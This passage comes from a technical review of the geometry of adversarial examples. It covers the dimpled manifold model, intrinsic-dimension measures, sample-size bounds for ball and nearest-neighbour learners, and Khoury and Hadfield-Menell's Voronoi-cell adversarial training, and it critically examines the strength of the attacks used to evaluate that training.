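Before the codimension account, Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that adversarial examples exist because the decision boundary tilts towards the data manifold and lies close to the data along directions in which the data vary little. They worked out the mathematics for linear classifiers. Their explanation requires only one such direction, whereas Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's depends on the codimension, the number of directions off the data manifold.

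Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a different shape for the boundary. They trained a network on data lying on a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, with the two classes in a chessboard pattern. Its boundary was nearly horizontal and followed the sheet closely, dipping just below the squares of one class and rising just above those of the other, instead of forming the vertical walls between squares that one might expect. They describe training as a fast "clinging" phase, in which the boundary moves close to the data manifold, followed by a slow "dimpling" phase, in which it develops shallow bulges that put each training point on the correct side.

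On this account, the shortest way across the boundary is nearly perpendicular to the manifold, so a perturbation looks like noise rather than the other class. Shamir and colleagues tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds it, and ran PGD either along the manifold or off it. The attacks off the manifold found much closer adversarial examples than the attacks along it, with perturbations only slightly larger than those of unrestricted attacks. The changes along the manifold were meaningful to a person, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2.

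The evidence for the two phases in realistic networks is weaker. Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50, a standard image network. The distance dropped during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. But they note that it was already small before training, because a random boundary in so many dimensions passes close to the data. Clinging may therefore explain little of the vulnerability in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, even though it is pronounced in two or three.

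The model explains a puzzling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They changed each training image slightly until a network misclassified it, relabelled it with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on these images alone. The new network had never seen a normally labelled cat, yet it classified many ordinary cats correctly. In the dimpled picture, the first network's boundary lies a distance ε below the cats, and the adversarial examples, labelled "guacamole", lie 2ε below them. The new boundary has to pass roughly ε above these examples, which puts it about ε below the original cats, almost where the old boundary was. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the result to features in the images that are useful for prediction but that people do not notice. Shamir and colleagues consider the two explanations compatible.

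The dimpled model and the leftover-weights explanation differ on what training does. Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop steep gradients perpendicular to the data during training, because these allow gentler dimples. In Melamed and colleagues' flat setting, the first layer cannot do this because its weights in those directions never change, and the steepness is there from the start. Melamed worked on both papers, and the later one is presented as a continuation of the earlier. Both explanations could hold for photographs, whose manifold presumably curves, so that a direction off the manifold at one image can be a direction along it at another. Melamed and colleagues leave open what happens on curved manifolds.

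Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples both on and off an approximate manifold. This limits how much any of these accounts can explain, because directions off the data cannot cause errors on it. On CIRCLES, the dense sampling removes nearly all errors on the data.

### The dimension of what a network has learned

More recent work measures dimensions inside trained networks. In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) seek to explain why adversarial training affects image and text models differently. It makes image classifiers much more robust but less accurate on clean images, while encoder language models such as BERT, which classify text, gain less robustness and lose little or no accuracy. They propose that training on adversarial examples off the manifold improves robustness, and training on those along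 it improves accuracy.

In an earlier version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (2024), Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions the data occupy at each layer of eight models and divided it by the layer's width. Where this ratio was low, meaning the codimension was high, more of the adversarial examples made at that layer were off the manifold. The ratio was lowest in the first layer of the image models and of text-generating models such as Llama 2, and in the last layer of BERT and its relative RoBERTa.

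They therefore perturbed BERT's last layer during training instead of its input layer. On Yelp reviews, average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks was 8.0% for ordinary BERT, 10.6% for a method that perturbs the first layer, and 75.9% for theirs, with clean accuracy unchanged at 97.0%. Their method also takes less GPU time, but the two versions of the paper give different figures. According to the 2025 abstract, it cuts GPU time by 25–33%, while according to the 2024 version, it needs only 25–33% of the time. For image classifiers, choosing the layer with the lowest ratio gives standard adversarial training, so the method offers nothing new.

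Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, turned from the data to the network's own idea of a class. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for, say, cats as all images to which it gives a cat probability above 0.9. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed that level. They measured how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

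$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th of their principal directions. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is 10.

For a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real images of one class, it was about 10. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower ratios and class regions farther from random points, but the most robust networks still had ratios of about 250. Most samples looked like noise, but people could recognise the horses, dogs and deer from one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%. The ratios for those three classes were between 80 and 140.

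Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires class regions with far fewer dimensions. Strictly, each of these regions has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to an image with a probability above 0.9 leaves it above 0.9. The participation ratio measures how spread out the samples are. The samples begin as noise, which has a ratio of 3,072. If a network classifies noise as a cat after a tiny change, the samples will still be spread like noise. A high ratio and a short distance from the noise to the class region are then largely the same finding, so their correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other.

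The short distance still matters, because if every class region comes close to every image, an adversary should be able to choose which wrong label the model gives with only a slightly larger perturbation. In experiments on image size, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that reaching a chosen class took only a slightly larger perturbation than reaching any wrong class, and that the gap narrowed as the number of input dimensions grew.

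## How many training points balls and cells need

On PLANES, a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 training points was more robust than a network trained adversarially on 6,498. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell explain the gap by working out how dense a sample of the data manifold each method needs to guarantee correct classification on the whole tube.

An idealised learner, called the ball learner here, represents adversarial training. It guarantees the correct label everywhere within a ball around each training point, with radius equal to the reach. Balls of this size around points of different classes can touch but not overlap. Outside the balls, the learner may assign any label.

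A training set is a δ-cover of the data manifold if every point of the manifold lies within δ of some training point. A smaller δ means a denser sample.

### Two guarantees

Any point q in the tube lies within ε of its closest point p on the data manifold. Since the sample is a δ-cover, some training point x lies within δ of p, so q is at most ε + δ from x.

The ball learner is certain to be right at q if q lies inside the ball around x, which holds if ε + δ is at most the reach. The nearest-neighbour classifier is right if no training point of another class is closer to q than x is. The reach is half the smallest gap between classes, so every training point of another class is at least 2·reach from p, and therefore at least 2·reach − ε from q. The classifier is right, apart from possible ties, if ε + δ ≤ 2·reach − ε. Rearranged, the two conditions are

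$$\text{ball learner: } \delta \le \text{reach}-\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{nearest neighbour: } \delta \le 2(\text{reach}-\varepsilon)$$

The nearest-neighbour classifier works with a δ twice as large because x only has to be closer to q than the training points from other classes are, and those points are all on the far side of the decision axis.

The number of points needed to cover the data manifold depends on its dimension k, not on the dimension of the surrounding space, which appears in neither condition. This number grows roughly as 1/δᵏ, so halving δ multiplies it by about 2ᵏ.

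Either condition can be impossible to meet in practice. The two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues have a reach of 0.15, so the nearest-neighbour guarantee requires δ below 0.3 even for tiny perturbations. With fifty million training points, the typical distance to the nearest one is still 1.2.

The nearest-neighbour guarantee also holds under some noise. If the training points lie up to τ off the manifold, a training point from another class may be up to τ closer to q, and the condition becomes δ ≤ 2(reach − ε) − τ.

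Both conditions are sufficient, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) note that sparser samples are enough on some manifolds. To prove that the ball learner needs more data, they had to find a case where the conditions are necessary.

### Flat sheets

Two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, a distance 2 apart, are such a case. The argument above allowed for the worst arrangement, in which q, p and x lie on a straight line. On a flat sheet, away from its edges, the step from x to p runs along the sheet and the step from p to q is at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem q is at most √(ε² + δ²) from x.

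The reach is 1, so the ball learner needs ε² + δ² ≤ 1. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs q to be closer to x than to any point on the other sheet, which can be as near as 2 − ε, so it needs ε² + δ² ≤ (2 − ε)². The ε² cancels, leaving δ² ≤ 4 − 4ε. The conditions become

$$\text{ball learner: } \delta \le \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{nearest neighbour: } \delta \le 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$$

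These conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee. If δ is any larger, some point q in the tube can lie outside every ball, where the ball learner may mislabel it. The nearest-neighbour classifier may also mislabel q, because a training point directly opposite it on the other sheet could be closest.

Dividing the larger δ by the smaller and raising the result to the power k gives the ratio of the sample sizes:

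$$\frac{\text{points for the ball learner}}{\text{points for nearest neighbour}} \approx \left(\frac{2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}}\right)^{k} = 2^k(1+\varepsilon)^{-k/2}$$

The ratio is close to 2ᵏ for small budgets and falls towards 2^(k/2) as ε approaches the reach. At ε = 0.5 it is about 2.7 for k = 2 and about 135 for k = 10.

The two PLANES squares have sides of length 20. At ε = 0.5, the nearest-neighbour classifier needs δ ≤ 1.41, which a square grid with a spacing of 2 achieves. That takes 11 points along each side, or 242 for both squares. The ball learner needs δ ≤ 0.87, so the spacing can be at most 1.22. That takes 18 points along each side, or 648 in total, 2.7 times as many.

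The gap is exponential in k, but so are both sample sizes. With k = 10 and sides of the same length, a square grid would need about 3 × 10¹³ points per sheet for the nearest-neighbour guarantee and 4 × 10¹⁵ for the ball learner, and nobody could collect either sample. The 2018 version gives the ratio as at least 2^(k/2), while the 2019 version gives this bound only up to a constant factor, which is safer because the formula for the size of a cover is exact only up to a constant.

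### How much of the tube the balls fill

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell offer a second argument, about volume. Suppose the balls around the training points and the tube have the same radius ε. The balls cannot fill more than the number of training points, |X|, times the volume of one ball. The tube has at least the volume obtained by placing a ball of dimension d − k, the codimension, at each point of the manifold, at right angles to it. Here d is the dimension of the whole space and vol(M) is the length, area or volume of the manifold, according to its dimension. The share of the tube that the balls cover is therefore at most

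$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d-k}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac d2+1\right)}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^k\,|X|}{\mathrm{vol}(M)}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The bound holds as long as ε does not exceed the distance from the data to the medial axis.

For a surface (k = 2), the first factor is 2π/d, so each ball has the same volume as the tube over a patch of the surface of area 2πε²/d. The two PLANES squares have a total area of 800, so with 450 training points and ε = 1, the balls cover at most about 3.5/d of the tube. In three dimensions this bound exceeds 1, so it does not limit coverage. At d = 502 (codimension 500), it is 0.7%. It rises to 2.6% with 1,682 points and to about 10% with 6,498.

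The balls cover so little because each ball narrows with distance from the sheet. At distance h from the sheet, its cross-section parallel to the sheet has radius √(ε² − h²), which falls to zero at h = ε. In high codimension, nearly all the volume of the tube is close to its outer surface, where the balls are narrowest.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also give a lower bound on the number of balls of radius 1 needed to fill the tube of radius 1 around a single sheet. For one PLANES square at d = 502, the bound is about 32,000, compared with 225 training points to cover the square itself. In fact, no finite set of balls centred on the sheet can fill the whole tube, because a point exactly 1 above the sheet is within 1 of only one point on the sheet, the one directly below it.

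This argument assumes that the balls and the tube have the same radius, which the ball learner's guarantee does not require. If the balls have radius 1 and the tube has radius 0.5, the balls around a sample with δ ≤ 0.87 cover the entire tube in any number of dimensions. The volume bound is therefore a reason to train with a larger budget than the classifier must withstand, wherever the gap between classes leaves room. It applies most directly to the usual practice of training and testing at the same budget.

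### What the guarantees predict for PLANES

For each of the three PLANES grids, the conditions for flat sheets give the largest budget at which each method is certain to be right on the tube:

| Training points | δ | Ball learner | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1,682 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 6,498 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

With 450 points the ball learner has no guarantee at any positive budget, which fits the failure of adversarial training on that grid. The results on the denser grids are harder to explain, because the balls around 1,682 points contain the whole tube up to a budget of 0.87, at any codimension. A network that classified every point in those balls correctly would therefore be robust at all smaller budgets.

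Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report in 2019 that training on even the densest grid made the networks only slightly more robust at high codimension, and they attribute this to the shrinking share of the tube that the balls cover. But on the 1,682-point grid, any adversarial example at a budget below 0.87 must lie inside a training ball, where training was supposed to make the network classify correctly. A more likely cause is that the PGD adversary missed these points during training, just as it stopped short of the boundary in the two-dimensional version.

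With 450 training points, the nearest-neighbour classifier was perfect at every budget tested, although its guarantee only covers budgets up to 0.75. The two grids are aligned, so each training point on the floor has a partner directly above it on the ceiling. The squared distances from a point at height h to the two partners differ only in their vertical parts, h² and (2 − h)², so the floor point is closer whenever h is below 1. The boundary is therefore the plane midway between the sheets, however coarse the grid. One training point on each sheet, placed opposite each other, would give the same boundary.

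Shifting the ceiling grid by half a cell in both directions would put a ceiling point directly above the centre of each floor cell, where the test points are. The classifier would then start to fail at a budget of 0.75, as the guarantee predicts, so the perfect score depends a good deal on the layout of the data. Even with shifted grids, the classifier would be guaranteed robust at budgets where the ball learner with the same 450 points has no guarantee.

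### Trained networks outside the balls

The number of training points a ball learner needs depends on how it labels points outside the balls. The theorem assumes the worst case, which is pessimistic because a real learner does not label those points arbitrarily. For example, suppose a learner can choose only flat boundaries and has one training point on the floor and one directly above it on the ceiling. The balls of radius 1 around these points touch at height 1, so the only flat boundary that passes between them is the plane midway between the sheets. With these two points, the learner is as robust as possible in any number of dimensions.

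Learning theory has a general result of this kind. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, consider a family of VC dimension v, with some member that is right on the perturbation set around every data point. They prove that about

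$$\frac{v+\log(1/p)}{\eta}$$

training examples, up to a constant factor, are enough to learn a classifier whose robust error is at most η with probability at least 1 − p. Ordinary learning, with no adversary, needs the same order of sample size. The result holds whatever changes the adversary may make. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) obtains the same growth in proportion to v/η.

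Their learner draws random subsets of the training data, keeping each example with probability one half. For each subset, it picks the classifier in the family that an adversary can fool on the fewest of those examples. The chosen classifiers then vote on each input. The vote is necessary because picking a single classifier this way, the formal counterpart of ordinary adversarial training, can fail even for a family of VC dimension 1, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019.

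This is consistent with the exponential gap. The ball learner chooses from all possible classifiers, a family with infinite VC dimension, so a label at one point gives no information about points outside the ball around it. Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee also allows a fraction η of new data points to have adversarial examples, whereas a δ-cover protects every point of the manifold. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters, so the guarantee is very weak for a network with millions of parameters trained on 50,000 images.

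Experiments on images show that trained networks are robust well beyond the training balls, though unevenly. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked the adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, and a similar network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They attacked only test images that the network classified correctly, using the same perturbation budget as in training. The attack succeeded on 6.4% of the Fashion-MNIST images, 9.7% of the MNIST images and 37.9% of the CIFAR-10 images.

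A new photograph almost never matches a training photograph to within 8/255 at every pixel, so nearly all of the CIFAR-10 test images lay outside the training boxes. A network that behaved arbitrarily outside the boxes would have had no measurable robustness. The 37.9% is probably too low, since the PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues fooled their network on nearly half of the images it had classified correctly. But the network was still robust on the rest.

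The theorem is right that robustness fades with distance from the training data. Zhang and colleagues represented each image by the values in one of a network's last layers and measured the average distance from each test image to its five nearest training images. On all three data sets, the attack tended to succeed more often on test images farther from the training data. The trend held whether the layer came from an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. Comparisons between data sets are less reliable because the attack budgets differed.

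They then moved test images slightly away from the training data by changing the contrast and brightness. In one version of the MNIST test, they turned the black background to a grey of 0.3 and left the white strokes unchanged. The network classified 98.1% of the altered digits correctly, against 98.2% of the originals. The attack succeeded on 99.95% of the altered digits, even with the perturbation budget cut from 0.3 to 0.21.

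The geometry of boxes may explain this result. Shifting the background by 0.3 puts the altered digit on the edge of the box of radius 0.3 around the original. The network was robust inside that box for about 90% of the original digits, so it usually still recognised the altered ones. An attack that starts from the edge can leave the box at once. Distance in the network's last layers explains the result less well, because the altered digits were hardly any farther from the training images by that measure.

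### How many flat pieces a robust boundary needs

Adding training points is not enough if the network cannot represent the boundary. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces, at most one per region. In two dimensions the pieces are line segments.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell count the segments needed to separate two concentric circles of radii r₁ < r₂. The boundary must go all the way round the inner circle while staying inside the outer one. The segment that covers the largest angle just touches the inner circle and has both ends on the outer one. Seen from the centre, it covers an angle of 2·arccos(r₁/r₂), so a full turn needs at least

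$$\frac{\pi}{\arccos(r_1/r_2)}$$

segments. For the CIRCLES data, with radii 1 and 3, this is 2.55, so a triangle is enough. To withstand a budget ε, the boundary must fit between circles of radii r₁ + ε and r₂ − ε. At ε = 0.9 these are 1.9 and 2.1, the formula gives 7.1, and the boundary needs at least 8 segments. The number grows without limit as ε approaches the reach of 1.

They extend the argument to concentric spheres in d dimensions. Let m be the radius of the sphere halfway between the classes, and let τ = reach − ε be the room left on either side of it. Each flat piece must fit between spheres of radii m − τ and m + τ, so by Pythagoras' theorem it fits inside a flat disc of radius √(4τm). The pieces together must have at least the surface area of the inner sphere of radius m − τ. Dividing that area by the area of one disc gives the number of regions N:

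$$N \ge \frac{2\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac d2\right)}\left(\frac{m-\tau}{\sqrt{4\tau m}}\right)^{d-1}$$

The published formula has m in place of m − τ in the numerator, which overstates the bound slightly. The bound grows exponentially with d when τ is less than about 0.17m.

A ReLU network needs at least 10⁴² regions to separate the spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, which have radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. It needs about 10³⁶⁴ to stay correct under perturbations of size up to 0.14.

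A network can have far more regions than units, because each ReLU unit is either on or off, so n units can create up to 2ⁿ regions. The bound on regions therefore requires only about 140 units to separate the spheres, and about 1,200 to withstand a budget of 0.14. The bound also depends on the kind of network. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that a classifier that receives the sum of the squared coordinates as an extra input can separate the circles with a single hyperplane, however small the gap. The ellipsoid network of Gilmer and colleagues, which squares its inputs, has a similar advantage.

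*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) bounds the number of parameters a ReLU network needs to label correctly the balls around any N training points. The number depends on ρ, the radius of the balls divided by half the smallest distance between training points of different classes. When ρ is tiny, about √N parameters are enough, the same as for fitting the points alone. More are needed as ρ grows. For some data sets in d dimensions, the first hidden layer must have at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) units. With 50,000 training points in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 and ρ = 0.5, that is 768 units, though real images may need fewer than the data set in the proof.

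Classifying the training balls correctly still takes far fewer parameters than classifying the balls around new points correctly. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) show that roughly N·d parameters are enough for the training balls when the classes are well separated and the balls are small enough. They also prove that a ReLU network can need a number of parameters exponential in d to reach low robust error on new data, even if the classes are linearly separable.

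Their construction places points on a regular grid in d − 1 of the coordinates and moves each one very slightly above or below a height of ½ in the last coordinate. The points above form one class and the points below form the other, so a classifier that checks the height makes no mistakes. But it is not robust, because a tiny vertical push changes its answer. A robust classifier has to ignore the height and recognise each point by its position on the grid. This is difficult because the ups and downs can follow any pattern, so the network must in effect memorise a list of labels whose length grows exponentially with d.

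If the data lie on a k-dimensional manifold, the number of parameters needed is instead exponential in k, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. That would mean far fewer parameters for images, but the sufficient size that Li and colleagues derive applies only to an adversary who stays on the manifold, which excludes perturbations into the rest of the tube.

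## Adversarial training against the whole Voronoi cell

In 2019 Khoury and Hadfield-Menell turned the advantage of the nearest-neighbour classifier over the ball learner into a training method. They kept the network and the training loop of ordinary adversarial training and let the adversary move anywhere in the cell of the training point x:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\hat x\,\in\,\mathrm{Vor}(x)} L(\theta,\hat x,y)\Big]$$

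This objective has no ε, the ball radius that someone has to choose in ordinary adversarial training. Small balls leave much of the tube untrained, and large ones overlap with those of other classes. Voronoi cells never overlap, and they adapt to the data. The wall between x and the nearest training point of another class is always halfway between them, so it is farther from x when that point is farther away. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider this a practical advantage, because nobody may know in advance how much robustness a data set allows.

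The adversary needs some way to stay inside the cell. In the Euclidean norm, a point x̂ is at least as close to x as to another training point z exactly when

$$2\,(z-x)\cdot\hat x \;\le\; \|z\|^2-\|x\|^2$$

This condition is linear in x̂. The point of the cell nearest to some position p minimises the quadratic function ‖x̂ − p‖² under one such condition for each z. Finding it is a quadratic program, which standard solvers can handle. PGD can use such a solver to bring the point back whenever a step leaves the cell.

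### A search that stops at the first wall

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's image experiments use the max norm, in which the conditions are not linear and the cell need not be convex. For such cases they replaced the projection with a simple check. For each training image x with label y in a batch:

1. Find the 10 training images nearest to x in each of the other classes. With ten classes, this gives 90 images.
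2. Start the adversarial example x̂ at x.
3. Take a small step from x̂ in the direction that raises the loss for label y.
4. Compare the new position's distance to x with its distances to the 90 images. If any of the 90 is closer than x, discard the step and stop. Otherwise, move x̂ to the new position and go back to step 3, until the adversary has used all its steps.
5. Train the network on x̂ with label y.

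If the training set never changes, the search in step 1 runs once, before training. On CIFAR-10 it has to run at every iteration, because data augmentation creates slightly altered copies of the images during training. In his doctoral thesis, *Geometric Sampling Theory, Triangulations, and Robust Machine Learning*, Khoury (2020) explains that 16 processor threads did this search in parallel, and training took about as long as ordinary adversarial training.

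In the example with class A points at (1, 1) and (1, 3) and a class B point at (2, 1), suppose the adversary starts from x = (1, 1) and uses Euclidean distance. Suppose also that each step has length 0.25 and the gradient always points mostly upwards and slightly to the right, so each step adds (0.07, 0.24). The adversary checks each position only against the B point, and a position passes if its first coordinate is at most 1.5.

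After two steps the adversary is at (1.14, 1.48), which is 0.5 from x. A ball constraint would have to stop it there, because larger balls around x and the B point would overlap. Under the Voronoi rule it continues, and after seven steps it is at (1.49, 2.68). The eighth step would lead to (1.56, 2.92), which is closer to the B point (1.97) than to x (2.00), so the adversary discards that step and the network trains on (1.49, 2.68) with the label A.

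A quadratic program would instead have moved (1.56, 2.92) back to (1.5, 2.92), and the adversary could have kept increasing the loss by moving along the cell wall. The simpler rule misses any higher-loss point farther along the wall, so the network trains against a weaker adversary than the one in the objective.

### Which training points limit the adversary

During its fifth step, the adversary crossed the line y = 2, the wall between the cells of the two A points. The algorithm compares x only with points of other classes, so it does not confine the adversary to the cell of x. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell see no benefit in stopping the adversary at such a wall, because the correct label is the same on both sides.

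The region the adversary can actually use is

$$R(x)=\{\,\hat x : \|\hat x-x\|\le\|\hat x-z\| \ \text{ for every training point } z \text{ of another class}\,\}$$

R(x) contains the cell of x and is usually larger, but it stays within the part of space that the nearest-neighbour classifier assigns to the class of x. Let x̂ be any point in R(x) and w its nearest training point. Then w is at least as close to x̂ as x is, and x is at least as close as any point of another class. Apart from ties, w must therefore belong to the class of x, so the nearest-neighbour classifier gives x̂ the same label as the training does. Conversely, any point that the classifier assigns to a class lies in R(x) for its own nearest training point x. The regions of one class therefore cover the same part of space as its cells, with more overlap. A network that solved the training problem perfectly would make the same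 predictions as the nearest-neighbour classifier, including the wrong ones.

These regions can be large, as in the example of the two parallel sheets. If the training points on the ceiling are dense, a position at height h above the floor lies in R(x) when its sideways distance from x is at most 2√(1 − h). The same expression appears in the sampling condition for the nearest-neighbour classifier on flat sheets. R(x) is unbounded in the directions of coordinates that are zero for all the data, because moving in those directions never changes which training point is closest.

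The method has no ε, but the adversary can still travel no farther than the number of steps multiplied by their length. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's 2019 paper gives neither number for training, so it is unclear how often the adversaries stopped at the boundary of the Voronoi cell and how often they ran out of steps.

Checking only 10 points per class is a second approximation. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell justify it by saying that very few points contribute to a cell in practice, but they give no counts. On CIFAR-10, it means checking 90 of the 45,000 training images in other classes, or 0.2%. Leaving out a point can only enlarge the region, and the enlarged region can contain places where the label is wrong. Suppose x has label A and is at (0, 0), ten points with label B are close to (2, 0), and an eleventh is at (0, 3). An adversary that moves straight up from x passes every check against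 the first ten. It can reach (0, 3), and the network then trains on a B point with the label A.

This cannot happen if the adversary moves at most half the distance from x to the nearest unchecked point. By the triangle inequality, a position at distance r from x can be closer to z than to x only if z is less than 2r from x, so the check is exact within that range. Kim and colleagues, who use Voronoi cells to measure robustness, rely on the same fact. When the perturbation budget exceeds half that distance, they calculate upper and lower bounds on accuracy, and for the upper bound they shrink the adversary's ball to just under half the distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe no such safeguard for training. In high-dimensional data, a point's tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours are often almost equally far away, so an adversary that can reach the wall of the tenth can often go far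 enough to cross the unchecked wall of the eleventh. It would still have to move in the right direction, and a perturbation that looks like noise rarely points towards another training image.

### Results on planes, digits and photographs

Since the method has no fixed budget, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell score each network over a range of budgets. Their measure is the normalised area under the curve (NAUC), the average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to some maximum:

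$$\mathrm{NAUC}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\mathrm{acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

The accuracy at each budget is the lowest the network gets under any of the attacks. If the budgets run up to 0.5, a network that classifies every input correctly up to 0.3 and none correctly beyond it scores 0.6.

| Data | Trained on balls | Trained on Voronoi cells |
|---|---|---|
| PLANES, codimension 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
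| PLANES, codimension 500 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, balls of radius 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, balls of radius 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On PLANES, the Voronoi constraint raised the score by 0.05 at both codimensions. The score fell by 0.07 between codimensions 10 and 500 for both kinds of network, so the constraint did not reduce the drop. According to the geometric argument it should have, because the cells cover the whole tube at any codimension, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was perfect on these data. The remaining errors must come from the network or from the search. An adversary that follows a single gradient path from each of 450 training points explores very few of the hundreds of directions off the planes.

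The largest improvement is on MNIST. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared their network with the published one of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained on max-norm boxes of radius 0.3. The two were almost equally robust to perturbations of up to 0.3, but at 0.4 the Voronoi network was 76.3% accurate and the other 2.6%. Almost all of the difference in area under the accuracy curves therefore comes from perturbations between 0.3 and 0.5, where the curves end. Over that range, the Voronoi network was on average about 35 percentage points more accurate.

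This comparison favours the new method, because the older network never trained on changes larger than 0.3. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore also trained a network on boxes of radius 0.4. After 100 passes through the data, it was much less robust than the published network at budgets up to 0.3. After 150 passes, it was more robust between 0.3 and 0.4 but somewhat less robust below 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply beyond 0.4. It scored 0.76, so the larger box and longer training accounted for 0.09 of the 0.14 improvement. The comparison includes no other radius, so training on boxes of a different size might close more of the gap.

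If a pixel is black in one digit and white in another, changing each pixel of the first digit by less than 0.5 cannot bring it closer in the max norm to the second digit than to the original. If all of a digit's neighbours differ from it in this way, its cell contains the entire box of radius 0.5, and Voronoi training on it resembles ordinary adversarial training with a very large box. A uniformly grey image, at the edge of this box, is exactly 0.5 from every MNIST digit because each has black background pixels, so it lies on the wall of every cell.

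On CIFAR-10 the two networks' scores tied. The network trained on Voronoi cells was less accurate on clean images but more accurate under large perturbations, so which network ranks higher depends on the perturbation size. The plot runs up to 30/255, almost four times the usual test budget, which gives considerable weight to the large perturbations where the Voronoi network did better. The 2019 abstract calls the method "competitive" on CIFAR-10.

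### How strong the attacks were

All these scores depend on the strength of the attacks used to measure them. The 2019 paper lists two attacks, FGSM and BIM. Khoury's thesis lists PGD, with 300 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, each at several step sizes, and FGSM as a check for gradient masking. Yet it reports exactly the same scores, and the same 76.3% and 2.6% on MNIST. BIM and PGD are almost the same attack in the max norm, so the thesis may describe the original tests more fully. Otherwise, either the stronger attacks left the scores unchanged to three digits, which would be surprising, or the figures were carried over from the earlier tests.

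Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had themselves argued in 2018 that gradient attacks can give a false impression of robustness. Athalye and colleagues had described "obfuscated gradients", which make adversarial examples harder for an attack to find but do not remove them. They concluded that seven of the nine recent defences they examined had this problem, but believed that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not. One warning sign they gave is a one-step attack doing better than an iterative one, which should be at least as good.

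Khoury and Hadfield-Menell saw this sign in the two-dimensional version of PLANES, where FGSM reached the boundary but PGD stopped short and moved partly along the data instead of away from them. They concluded that the network's gradients had adapted to the particular attack used in training.

Their evidence supports only a narrower conclusion, because BIM, which is also iterative, succeeded. In the max norm, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, as BIM does, so a small gradient does not slow it down the way it did on PLANES, unless the entries are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks against this max-norm version. A small gradient is also normal for a network that is confidently correct, because its loss is already close to zero and can hardly change nearby.

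They also built an attack that needs no gradients. For a test image x and a budget of 0.3 in the max norm, it takes every other test image in turn and moves each pixel of x towards that image's value by at most 0.3. The attack succeeds if the network gives any of the resulting images a different label from x. This reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 90.6%, compared with 88.79% for the best attack known at the time, which had full access to the network. That is impressive for such a simple method, but it does not show that uninformative gradients had caused other attacks to miss many errors, since the attack with full access still found more. Because uninformative gradients cannot protect a network from this attack, it would have been a useful test of the Voronoi-trained networks, but the 2019 paper does not report such a test.

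AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, combines gradient attacks that choose their own step sizes with one that uses no gradients. There seems to be no published AutoAttack result for a Voronoi-trained network, so the 76.3% on MNIST is weaker evidence than the robust accuracies that researchers now report. It is also hard to compare with them because it uses a perturbation budget of 0.4, which is larger than the standard 0.3 for MNIST.

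The method has had little outside scrutiny. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists the 2019 paper by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell only as a preprint, and the published version of the paper by Kim and colleagues still cites it as one. Khoury's dissertation committee approved the thesis that includes this work, but there seems to be no conference or journal version and no independent replication.

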